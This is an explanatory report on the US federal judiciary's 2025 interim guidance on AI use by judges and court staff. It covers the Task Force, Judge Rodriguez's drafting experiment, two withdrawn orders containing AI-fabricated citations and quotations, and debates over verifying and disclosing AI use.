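# The US federal judiciary's 2025 interim guidance on AI use by judges and court staff

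## What the guidance is and how its contents became known

The interim guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of temporary recommendations on how judges and staff in the US federal courts may use AI tools. The AI Task Force, an advisory group of judges and court employees, wrote it. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (AO), which gives the federal courts administrative support, sent it to all of them on 31 July 2025. It was the office's first such guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

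The judiciary has not published the text of the guidance. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a four-page letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The office's director, Judge Robert J. Conrad Jr., signed the letter (the Conrad letter) on 21 October 2025. At the time, the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, was asking about two error-ridden court orders that staff had prepared with generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces new text or other content on request.

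### How the federal courts govern themselves

The weight of such a document depends on who sent it, and the AO is not the judges' superior. According to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Administration*, the judiciary's description of its structure, day-to-day responsibility lies with each court. A court appoints its support staff and supervises its spending. Its judges decide important policy together and hire a clerk of court, an executive who manages its information technology. Each judge also has chambers, a personal office of law clerks, assistants and interns, and largely decides how that office works.

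Two kinds of body, both made up of judges, sit above the individual courts. A circuit judicial council oversees the courts of one region and can make orders for the administration of justice there. The Judicial Conference makes national policy for the federal courts. It meets twice a year and supervises the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO), according to U.S. Courts' *Governance & the Judicial Conference*.

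Section 604 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Duties of Director generally*, defines the director's job. The director is the courts' administrative officer, under the supervision and direction of the Judicial Conference. He supervises administrative matters in the clerks' offices, sets the pay of law clerks and other employees where no other law does so, buys equipment, signs contracts and runs a program for managing security vulnerabilities. He may issue regulations to carry out these functions, and the Supreme Court or the Judicial Conference may assign him further duties. None of the listed duties lets him direct how a judge decides a case, researches a point of law or drafts an opinion. The statute therefore gives him more authority over the purchase and security of AI tools than over how judges use them.

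AI policy is similarly decentralized. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on AI use.

### The Task Force and the earlier warnings

Conrad set up the Task Force in early 2025. Its members, drawn from every type of federal court, are judges, court unit executives (the managers of court offices), and information technology and chambers staff. The judiciary has said little about who they are. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Reuters report, gives the number of members as 24 and identifies the chair as federal appeals judge Sidney Thomas.

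Conrad charged the Task Force with identifying the issues that AI raises for the judicial branch and recommending new or updated policies. He said in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025* that those recommendations go to the Judicial Conference. The Conference can make policy for the courts, while the Task Force can only propose it. The Task Force wrote the interim guidance to cover the time until that process produces a lasting policy.

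The AO had been warning courts about AI before the Task Force existed. Conrad told the senators that "since last year", meaning 2024, his office had pointed out the risks AI tools pose to sensitive information, judicial opinions and procurement. It had also sent courts background material on litigants' use of AI in their filings. Judges and staff also received resources from elsewhere, including information from an AI resource center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Conrad's letter does not give the dates or wording of the 2024 warnings, and no other public account of them has come to light. Judging by his description, they identified risks, whereas the 2025 guidance also recommends conduct.

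### The memorandum of 31 July 2025

The guidance reached the courts with a memorandum from Conrad with the subject line "Interim Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary and Artificial Intelligence Task Force Update". The public knows this because Julien X. Neals of the District of New Jersey, one of the judges under inquiry, cited the memorandum in a letter (Neals, 2025).

Conrad said the guidance is for all federal judges, chambers staff and other judiciary personnel. It covers the use, procurement and security of AI tools, and includes recommendations on oversight, accountability, the confidentiality of court data and AI education. Its stated aim is to let courts use and experiment with AI tools while preserving the integrity and independence of the federal courts. Both courts that want to try a tool and judges who distrust the technology can find support in that aim.

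Conrad's wording suggests that the guidance is advisory. He said it contains "general, non-technical suggestions" and "recommendations", and provides "temporary guideposts" while more permanent guidance and policy are developed. He mentioned no penalty, no duty to report AI use to the AO and no requirement that a court adopt anything. By his account, a judge who disregards the advice faces no consequence under the guidance itself, although other duties, such as those in the judges' code of conduct, still apply.

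Neals read it the same way. He told Conrad that his chambers now had a written ban on using generative AI for legal research and for drafting opinions and orders, "pending definitive guidance from the AO". He thus felt free to forbid experimentation in his own chambers, though the document he had received was meant to allow it, and he did not regard that document as final.

### From circulation to disclosure

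The guidance attracted no known public notice for almost three months, until Grassley's inquiry. On 6 October 2025 he wrote to Neals and to Judge Henry T. Wingate of the Southern District of Mississippi about the faulty orders. Neals replied through the AO, sending Conrad a letter on 20 October to pass on to Grassley. In a footnote, he quoted Conrad's own memorandum. Conrad enclosed both judges' answers with his letter to Grassley of 21 October and sent an identical letter to Senator Richard Durbin.

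Grassley published the correspondence on 23 October. In the accompanying Senate Judiciary Committee release, *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, he called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" AI policies, which suggests he did not think the interim guidance was enough.

A judiciary spokesperson declined to share a copy of the guidance with FedScoop, the technology news site that published *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. The courts also refused to give a copy to Bloomberg Government, which reported the refusal on 1 December. Neither outlet gave a reason, and no official explanation has surfaced elsewhere. The guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, according to InternetUA, and no release has come to light since.

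Some coverage obscured the order of events. An article posted on 28 October 2025 by MeriTalk, a government technology publication, opens by saying that the judiciary released guidance after two judges had issued orders riddled with errors. Since the article appeared five days after Grassley's release, a quick reading could make the guidance seem like a response to the scandal. Further down, the article correctly dates the guidance to July. The courts received it more than two months before Grassley wrote to the judges. The Task Force already existed by 7 April, when Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) mentioned it.

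The MeriTalk version is right that the guidance came after at least one of the errors. Neals's chambers released his faulty opinion on 30 June, and defense counsel pointed out the mistakes on 22 July, nine days before the AO sent the memorandum. It is unclear whether the episode hurried the Task Force, and neither Conrad nor Neals linked it to the guidance.

### How reliable the sources are

The only published words from the memorandum are two sentences that Neals quoted in a footnote from its second page. They describe the guidance's purpose ("to allow for the use of and experimentation with AI tools") and its temporary status. Because they describe the guidance rather than give it, they appear to come from Conrad's covering memorandum and not from the Task Force's advice. If so, none of the advice's own wording is public.

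Readers therefore depend on Conrad's paraphrase for the advice. It can be checked in one place, because his letter to the senators includes the same two sentences about purpose without marking them as a quotation. The letter adds "the judicial process" to the federal courts as something to preserve and drops "only" before "temporary guideposts", but neither change alters the meaning much. The close match suggests that whoever drafted the letter had the memorandum at hand, which is some reason to trust the rest of the paraphrase. But two sentences are a small sample, and Conrad was writing to a committee that was questioning the judiciary's conduct, which gave him a motive to emphasize the cautious parts.

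Conrad's letter is a better guide to the guidance's contents than the press accounts, which add almost nothing to it and in some cases distort it. FedScoop quoted Conrad accurately and with attribution. MeriTalk called the guidance "voluntary", which is a fair inference but not a word in the letter. It also reported that the guidance does not recommend using AI to decide cases, which is weaker than Conrad's statement that it cautions against delegating such decisions. InternetUA's Ukrainian version is stronger than the letter, saying that judges must check AI output when Conrad described this as a recommendation. CDO Magazine (2025), drawing on MeriTalk, attributed Conrad's sentence about ChatGPT and Google Gemini to Grassley.

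### Published policies elsewhere, and what remains uncheckable

Other court systems have released comparable documents. On 10 October 2025, the same week as Grassley's letters to the two judges, the New York State Unified Court System's press release *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced an AI policy for the state courts' judges and staff. The policy, the New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is public and sets mandatory requirements. The committee behind it later reprinted it, with a list of the committee's members, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

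The judiciary of England and Wales also publishes its advice to judges. In October 2025 it issued a new version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). It announced that this replaced the April 2025 version and listed what it had added.

New York's interim policy and the English guidance were both published, so the federal text's temporary and advisory status are weak explanations for keeping it private. Security might be a better one, since the federal guidance deals with the security of AI tools and Conrad complained in his annual report of "relentless cyberattacks" on the courts' systems. That is a guess, however, and security would more readily justify withholding a few passages than the whole text.

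Outsiders don't have the text, so they cannot tell how complete Conrad's summary is. He ended his list of topics with "among other areas", and he reported no specific advice on two topics he named, procurement and AI education. He gave decision-making and case adjudication as examples of the core judicial functions that courts should not delegate to AI, but the guidance may or may not define those functions. It may also approve or rule out particular products, and some of its recommendations may be worded more firmly than his summary. The AO could have revised the guidance since July 2025 without anyone outside the courts noticing.

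The origins of its ideas are equally hard to trace. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for state and federal judges published five months earlier in the Sedona Conference's law journal, offers "general, non-technical advice", nearly the same phrase Conrad later used. The Task Force may have borrowed from it, or the two groups may have independently chosen similar words because they were writing for the same readers.

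## Choosing tasks, tools and data

The interim guidance lets federal judges and their staff use and experiment with AI tools, so a chambers mainly has to decide where to limit that use. According to Conrad's letter for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the guidance warns courts against "delegating core judicial functions to AI". The letter gives decision-making and case adjudication as examples. The guidance also recommends "extreme caution", especially when AI helps with novel legal questions.

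Conrad's summary does not settle what counts as "delegating" a core judicial function. A judge who lets a program pick the winner and signs the result has delegated the decision. It is less clear whether a judge delegates anything by asking a program for a recommendation, or by deciding first and then having it write the reasons. Judges have long let law clerks draft opinions and still treated the decisions as their own, so drafting can be mere assistance. But a judge who writes out the reasons sometimes finds that they do not support the tentative decision, and one who hands off the writing may lose that check. Because Conrad introduced his two examples of core functions with "including", there may be others, such as judging a witness's credibility or finding the facts in a trial without a jury.

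The warning about novel questions is fairly mild. Conrad wrote of "using AI to aid in addressing" them, so he assumed that some judges would. He gave no reason for the warning, but one may be that a language model writes by predicting likely words from patterns in its training text. The likely answer is often right when many courts have already answered a question. If no court has, the model can still produce a fluent answer, and the judge has few authorities to check it against. A judge may also not know that a question is novel until someone has researched it, perhaps with the same tool.

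### From scheduling to the outcome

Scheduling and clerical work fall well outside both warnings. Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the Task Force, gave examples from the appeals courts in September 2026, according to InternetUA. The Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals the previous year, uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use it to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against local procedural and technical rules. Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit said these checks let the clerk's office ask a litigant to correct and refile a document, and that the AI does not decide to turn an appeal away. Sutton's distinction also applies to calendars, since arranging hearing dates is clerical work but refusing to postpone a trial is a ruling.

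Conrad's account does not discourage chambers from using AI to summarize filings. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that before a hearing, Rodriguez feeds the court papers into a tool that produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. His clerks used to spend 30 minutes to an hour on such a timeline. In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, another judge in Rodriguez's district, sees organizing material this way as a means to give judges more time for contested issues. As far as outsiders can tell, the guidance lets judges decide how much to rely on the summary. A judge who reads only the summary will miss any argument the software leaves out.

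Legal research is the most common use of AI in federal chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). The known wording of the interim guidance does not single out legal research unless the question is novel. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of the Middle District of Florida told a conference that he had used an AI tool in the middle of a hearing to research a question that had just come up, as Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported. The tool's speed is attractive, but research during a hearing leaves little time for the independent verification that the guidance recommends. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* also warns that a judge who takes information or analysis from AI may rely on material that the parties have had no chance to rebut.

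A chambers could hardly keep AI out of its research altogether. Neals, who forbids generative AI for research and drafting, pointed out that ordinary research tools now have AI built in and that nobody can use them without it. Even his chambers' cite checker, which tests the citations in a draft opinion, contains AI from the vendor. He therefore distinguished between using generative AI to draft content and using a research tool that happens to include AI. That distinction works for a search engine that ranks cases, but less well for a research service that writes answers to legal questions, because the service is both a research tool and a text generator. A chambers policy therefore needs to specify which functions of a product staff may use, not only which products.

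Some drafting tasks require much more judgment than others. Federal judges have tried AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard of the Southern District of California uses it for first drafts of orders, according to Bloomberg Government. A clerk can check a procedural history line by line against the docket, the official record of the case. Findings of fact are more difficult because the writer has to decide which testimony matters and whom to believe. Conrad's summary doesn't distinguish between these kinds of drafting.

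Deciding the outcome of a case is the only task that the guidance's known wording plainly covers, and even there the judge has some discretion. A judge who asks a chatbot which side should win and then decides independently is not, strictly speaking, delegating the decision. But the chatbot's answer may pull the judge's own view toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* warns judges about this, and the risk seems smaller if the judge reaches a decision before consulting the tool.

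### The Rodriguez experiment

Rodriguez tried AI on the hardest kind of drafting, using a case he had already decided. He had presided, without a jury, over a trial in which advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged two dozen provisions of S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. The trial involved about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. His 130-page ruling on part of the case took ten months by the traditional method, according to Bloomberg Government.

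In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) described how the court's IT department vetted Merlin, a company that sells software for searching legal documents. His chambers then uploaded about a thousand documents, including testimony, exhibits, briefs and his earlier orders, to a secure site built for the project. Merlin's system retrieves relevant passages from those documents and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Rodriguez asked it to draft findings only after he had published his own, and he kept the published ruling off the site so that the model could not copy it.

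Rodriguez also compared two summaries of curbside voting in Texas. Merlin produced one in seconds, drawing on several witnesses. An intern wrote the other from one witness's testimony on one day of the trial. Rodriguez found the intern's version more focused and said it would have been more useful to paste into an opinion. Because the two had different assignments, the comparison is weak evidence of which was more accurate.

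For the first drafting test, Rodriguez asked for findings of fact and conclusions of law on one claim, that a ban on certain paid canvassing near mail-in ballots violated the First Amendment. Merlin used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce 1,685 summaries of the uploaded material, then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest discussed other parts of the law and even parties whom the court had dismissed from the case. The model applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, as Rodriguez had done in his own ruling. But he suspected that it did so because the plaintiffs, who favored that test, had filed more briefs, and Merlin had no legal database for checking which test applied.

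His second prompt asked only for facts, named the parties to cover, defined the disputed provision and listed five topics. This time the model wrote ten pages, which he called impressive, with specific and accurate examples of how groups had cut back their work. One group had dropped its "caravan to the polls", and another had replaced some canvassing with texts and phone calls.

The improvement came largely from the judge. Rodriguez acknowledged that he had to build "some judgments and assumptions about the facts and claims" into the prompt. He had already ruled for the plaintiffs, and he asked for facts "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" their speech and for examples of witnesses' confusion about the law. He did not ask for evidence that pointed the other way, so the test shows that the model could gather support for a conclusion, but not whether it could weigh conflicting evidence.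 A judge who wrote such a prompt before deciding a case would get a one-sided account of the evidence.

Some of the time savings are also conjecture. Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that a checked AI draft could have cut ten months to two, but his article does not report timing that process. The article covers one case, in which one judge assessed the output, and does not count errors.

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed his ruling on the canvassing ban. Judge Edith Jones (2026), in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, held that he was wrong to strike down the whole provision and that sovereign immunity protected the state officials. The reversal rested on law, not on any use of AI, but it shows how much findings depend on the legal question behind them. Merlin's second draft included witnesses' doubts about whether tea, coffee or T-shirts counted as illegal compensation for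 canvassers. Jones treated similar examples in the ruling as hypotheticals that could not support a challenge to the whole provision. An AI draft could have reported the testimony accurately and still organized it around a legal theory that failed on appeal.

In a footnote, Jones mentioned a newspaper interview in which Rodriguez had described using AI in a Texas election case. She was not sure it was this case, but wrote that the public must not perceive "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". *Judging AI* addresses part of her concern, since the drafting prompts came after the ruling. That timing does not address the use of Merlin's search function, because Rodriguez had brought in the company to help his chambers find evidence while drafting. Her footnote suggests that even a careful experiment can somewhat reduce trust in a judge.

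In the article, Rodriguez wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he filed and would not "currently" do so. According to Wu, by April 2026 Rodriguez sometimes had it draft a ruling after he had decided the outcome. Conrad's wording gives more support to having AI draft after the judge decides than before, although it does not expressly approve drafting after the decision.

### Approving tools and protecting data

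According to Conrad, the guidance suggests that courts consider specifying which tasks "locally approved AI tools" may perform. He did not say whether a district's judges, its IT staff or each judge individually would approve the tools. In Rodriguez's court, the IT department vetted Merlin, and his own staff must clear any new AI tool with him, according to Bloomberg Government. Conrad said the guidance reminds "those who approve the use of AI" that they are also accountable for the resulting work.

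Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who leads the judiciary's AI pilots, told FedScoop in May 2025 that this decentralization was a strength because one court can test something that others may then adopt. Rodriguez went further and argued that judges, not court administrators, should decide how far to trust AI output, because judges already have the legal authority to make life-or-death decisions. His argument is stronger for choosing tasks than for setting security rules. A judge who relies on a bad AI draft risks a reversal and a damaged reputation, but a leak of case material harms litigants and witnesses who did not choose the tool.

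Only the headings of the federal advice on procurement, confidentiality and security are public. When a clerk pastes a document into an outside chatbot, a copy goes to the provider's computers. The provider may store it, use it to train later models or lose it in a security breach. The court cannot reliably get the copy back, which matters most if the document is under seal or contains medical records or an informant's name. A contract can reduce the danger. Rodriguez noted that many commercial providers agree not to train on what users enter, but he advised users to confirm this and check the provider's cybersecurity before uploading anything sensitive.

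Limiting what staff can see also helps. Neals stressed that the intern who used ChatGPT had no access to sealed, privileged or other nonpublic case information, but he did not say what the intern typed. Even a plain research question, such as a request from chambers for cases that support dismissal, can hint at how the judge is leaning, and in a securities case like his that hint could be worth money.

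### Three published answers

Three published texts answer questions that Conrad's summary leaves open. They show the range of choices a court has, but they are not evidence of what the unpublished guidance contains. The first is *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, nonbinding advice by five judges and a computer scientist. The second is New York's interim policy, which binds everyone in the state's courts. The third is the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), for England and Wales.

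| Decision | *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* | New York State Unified Court System | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | Suitable for depositions, exhibits, briefs and motions | Perhaps among AI's most valuable uses | Useful, but judges must always read the underlying documents |
| Legal research | Acceptable if the tool's training covered a comprehensive set of reputable legal authorities | General-purpose AI unsuitable, even on a private system | Not recommended, except as a reminder of familiar material |
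| Drafting | Routine administrative orders; editing of draft opinions | Memos, letters and speeches; general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal writing | Emails, memoranda and presentations |
| Choice of tool | Users review terms of service and settings | Only products on a central list, after a training course | Users make sure the tool is secure and use work devices |
| Data in public tools | Nothing confidential unless the user is reasonably confident of protection | No confidential information and no court filings, even public ones | Nothing that is not already public |

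The sharpest disagreement is about research. The English text is the most skeptical, partly because chatbots' answers about the law are often based heavily on American material, which is less of a problem in a US court. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment of 2025 products has become less accurate as models have improved, but the duty to read the evidence in person applies however good the software is.

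New York and England also differ on public court filings. An English judge may enter information that is already public into a chatbot, but a New York judge may not upload even a public filing. The New York State Unified Court System explains that a court might later seal the record, or someone may have failed to black out private details, and entering the document in a public tool would make the exposure permanent. New York nevertheless approves the free version of ChatGPT, but users may not give it party names or docket numbers either, so it is of little use for work on an actual case. Under the policy, approval means that a product is technically safe, not that it suits a given task, and supervisors may still forbid it.

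Rodriguez's experiment would have fared differently under each text. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, which he helped write, supports using AI to search and summarize a trial record, but the only orders it lists for AI drafting are routine administrative ones. In New York he could not have used Merlin, because it was not on the approved list of October 2025. The English guidance would have let him choose the tool, provided he made sure it was secure and read the evidence himself.

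## Checking AI output and deciding what to disclose

The interim guidance recommends that users "review and independently verify" everything any AI tool produces. According to Conrad's letter for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, it also reminds users, and those who approve a tool's use, that they are accountable for any work AI helped them produce. Accountability is firmer than the recommendation to verify, because a reminder implies that the duty already existed.

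Conrad did not explain "independently". It could mean checking the output against a source other than the AI, or having someone other than the AI's user check it. The first seems the minimum, because a language model that invented a case may also produce false confirmation that the case exists. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas set a similar standard for lawyers in 2023. *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (Browning, 2025) reports that he required a human being to check AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases.

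### What a checker has to look up

How to check AI output depends on the kind of statement. For a citation, the checker finds the decision in a database, confirms its name, court and year, and makes sure that no later court has overruled it. For a quotation, the checker finds the words in the decision itself. Checking a case's outcome takes more reading, because the output may cite a real case correctly but report the opposite result. For a fact about the dispute, the checker turns to the complaint, the testimony or the exhibits, because a legal database is little help.

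Judge Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana state appeals judge who helped write *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, includes all four checks in the ten-phase drafting routine he describes in *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025). The AI reviews the draft first, with a prompt to be wary of legal authority that seems "too on-point". Staff then run the citations through Westlaw, Lexis or a similar service, and a person compares every factual assertion with the record. Schlegel also suggests keeping a log of the AI's mistakes so that chambers learn which kinds of argument it handles badly.

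Before sending out an order, Magistrate Judge Goddard and her clerks also use AI to look for nonexistent decisions that a model has presented as real (hallucinations), according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. This is a sensible extra check, but it can't replace looking the cases up. Ordinary cite-checking software has a similar limitation. Wingate's and Neals's cite checkers both contain AI, and both judges said their clerks verify the results.

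Conrad's letter applies verification to all AI output, which would include summaries. The only sure way to verify a summary is to read the document, which uses up much of the time the summary saved. Conrad mentions no lighter standard for low-stakes work, though chambers will probably apply one.

### The CorMedix opinion

The first of the two withdrawn rulings came in a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them about its efforts to win approval for a product that reduces catheter infections. CorMedix asked Neals to dismiss the suit, and on 30 June 2025 his chambers issued an opinion refusing.

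ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the opinion's errors, which Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, listed in a letter on 22 July. Three of the cited cases had the opposite outcome from the one the opinion gave. For example, the opinion cited *Dang v. Amarin* as applying a doctrine under which courts assume a company knows about problems with its core products, but the court in *Dang* had rejected that argument and dismissed the complaint. Five quotations did not appear in the decisions cited for them. Two more were statements that nobody had accused the defendants of making, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which is an especially serious mistake in a fraud case about what a company told investors.

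The errors all favored the shareholders, who won the motion. The intern may have been looking for authority to support a result already chosen, although Neals did not reveal what the intern had asked ChatGPT. The errors may also have been harder to notice because they supported that result. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* warns of confirmation bias, in which people accept an AI's answer because it matches what they already believe.

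By the time Lichtman wrote his letter, plaintiffs in another securities case had cited the opinion as new authority, and their opponents had pointed out some of its errors. Lichtman mentioned that dispute in the letter, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy excerpted in *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). Lawyers with no part in the CorMedix case may therefore have noticed the errors first.

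Neals had the opinion removed from the docket on 23 July, explaining only that it had been "entered in error". On 19 August, he issued a 60-page replacement in which he again refused to dismiss the suit (Neals, 2025). In a footnote, he acknowledged that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but did not mention AI or the errors. Grassley (2025) complained in a letter to Neals that the replacement did not mention the withdrawn decision. Grassley had overlooked the footnote, though he was right that the opinion left out the errors.

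Neals gave a fuller explanation in October, writing that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policies of both his chambers and the school. Draft opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, but this early draft had skipped them. The chambers ban was only oral at the time but is now written. Neals also said he had strengthened the review process, without giving details.

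### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, Judge Wingate issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term order pending a fuller hearing) blocking a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Most of the known errors in the order concerned the case itself. Law&Crime's *'Never seen anything like this'* reports that 11 of the 12 plaintiffs the order named had never been plaintiffs, and that two state officials named as defendants had never been defendants. The order also quoted phrases that were not in the state law and relied on four people's sworn declarations, which were not in the record.

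Lawyers for the state's attorney general reported the errors on 22 July in an unopposed motion. The next day, Wingate replaced the order with a version still date-stamped 20 July. Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, reported that the new version still cited a 1974 appeals court decision they could not find. Either the case did not exist or the citation was wrong, which suggests that chambers had not fully checked the corrected order either.

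The state then asked Wingate to put both versions on the docket and explain what had happened. It argued that press reports had already quoted the faulty passages and that erasing the order made the confusion harder to fix (ABA Journal, *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*). Wingate refused on 1 August, the day after the AO sent the interim guidance. "No further explanation is warranted," he wrote, citing a rule that lets courts correct clerical mistakes (ABA Journal, *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*).

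Wingate (2025) did explain in October, after Grassley's inquiry, telling Conrad that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesize public information from the docket. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight". He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. The state had not asked him to lift the order, which gives him some support. But a judge deciding whether to block a law relies on sworn evidence, so declarations missing from the record are more serious than a clerical error.

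Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This would catch invented cases, and invented quotations if someone reads the printouts, so it would help more with the CorMedix errors than with Wingate's own, which included nonexistent plaintiffs and declarations. To catch those, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file. Wingate did not say whether the new review includes that.

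### Why nobody caught the errors

Both judges blamed the docketing of an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. They described this in almost identical sentences, so their letters are not wholly independent accounts. Neither said who had docketed the draft or whether he had read it himself, although Grassley had asked both to describe the human review. If their explanation is complete, neither chambers verified its draft before docketing it. Controls on docketing would then matter as much as careful checking, but Conrad's summary of the guidance mentions none.

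Both orders came before the guidance, so they can't show whether it works. But they support its reasoning, because any of the checks described above would have caught at least some of the errors.

The normal review might still have missed others. The intern had not told anyone about ChatGPT, and a reviewer who thinks a person wrote a draft will mostly look for human mistakes, such as typos, weak reasoning or outdated law. Law clerks rarely invent quotations and attribute them to real cases. A reviewer who knows that AI contributed has reason to check every quotation and outcome instead of a sample. Magistrate Judge Willie Epps of the Western District of Missouri reviews his clerks' drafts far more critically now that they use AI, according to *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), an article for a company that sells legal software.

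A ban does little to solve this problem. The CorMedix intern had already broken one. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but anyone who breaks it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Goddard, who has written guidelines for her staff, told Bloomberg Government that students who learned to write with generative AI may arrive in chambers "thinking that's fine". Staff who are allowed to use AI have less to lose by admitting it. Rodriguez lets his staff use it but has them check everything it generates against Westlaw or Lexis.

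It is less clear who is accountable. Nobody had approved the intern's use of ChatGPT, so the guidance's reminder to approvers would have applied to no one, and the intern and the judge would have been responsible. Both judges said they had taken "appropriate action" over the staff member's conduct but did not say what they had done. Conrad's letter lists the consequences lawyers can face for filing bad papers, including contempt, referral to the state bar and sanctions under Rule 11, the federal rule on the accuracy of court filings, but it has no such list for judges.

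Judges have ethical duties of competence and diligence, and Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor at Fordham, said they can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers. However, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer, "but it's not true in the other direction". Wingate gave an explanation only after a Senate committee chairman sought one.

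### Whom to tell

The guidance is less strict about disclosing AI use than about checking AI output, since a judge can follow its advice and still decide not to disclose. According to Conrad, it recommends that AI users consider whether to disclose their use and to whom. They should also consider whether transparency fits with other ethical considerations, professional obligations, local rules and practices, confidentiality and the integrity of the judiciary.

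Some of these factors can favor disclosure. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* notes that local rules may require it, and connects this to the duty to avoid *ex parte* communication (contact about a case without all the parties' knowledge). Confidentiality usually weighs against disclosure, because describing how chambers used a tool may reveal how the judge reached a decision.

The case for compulsory disclosure depends largely on the audience, and it is very strong inside chambers. A judge reviewing a draft needs to know that AI helped with it, and a clerk who tells the judge reveals nothing to outsiders. The notice is most useful if it names the tool and marks the passages the tool affected.

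If AI gave the judge information or analysis from outside the parties' filings, the parties have a good claim to know, since they may want to rebut it. Their claim is weaker if the software only put their own exhibits in order. Disclosure is more useful before the ruling, when the parties can still respond, than afterward, when it mostly helps the losing side look for grounds to appeal.

Public disclosure is less common. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit has voluntarily described his use of generative AI in opinions in an insurance case and a criminal sentencing case. He called it a "mini-experiment", according to Browning. The two withdrawn orders also raise the question of what to tell the public after a mistake. Neals and Wingate both said they had removed the faulty texts so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would rely on them. That concern is fair, but clearly labeling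 the orders as withdrawn would have addressed it without hiding the text. Both orders remained on the docket as attachments to the lawyers' complaints.

### Should judges follow the rules they set for lawyers?

Grassley argued that judges should meet at least the standard they set for lawyers, because their rulings bind people. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how nonexistent authorities got into a brief. Grassley (2025) asked Wingate how those errors differed from the ones he had called clerical. Wingate defined "clerical" in his reply but did not compare the errors.

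In a Senate speech, Grassley praised a new rule by Judge John Cronan of the Southern District of New York and urged judges to hold themselves to the same standard. He also noted that well-resourced parties had exposed both faulty orders. If the same thing had happened to a poor or self-represented litigant, he said, "the truth may never have come to light" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). This may be his best argument, because when courts rely on the losing side to find errors, people who can't afford good lawyers are less protected.

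Cronan's rule applies to lawyers, not to his own chambers. *Individual Rules and Practices in Civil Cases* (Cronan, 2025) requires any lawyer who signs an AI-assisted filing to attach a signed certification. The certification must state whether the signer personally reviewed the filing for accuracy and describe in detail the steps taken to verify the authorities and facts that came from AI. If the lawyer does not comply, Cronan may strike the filing or impose sanctions. His *Model Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (Cronan, 2025) is mainly a record of checking, with five blank lines for the verification steps but no question about which tool the lawyer used or for which passages.

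Browning, a retired Texas appeals court justice, also argued for transparency under clear guidelines, saying that judges' use of AI to research and draft opinions threatens public trust. He did not propose a particular form of notice.

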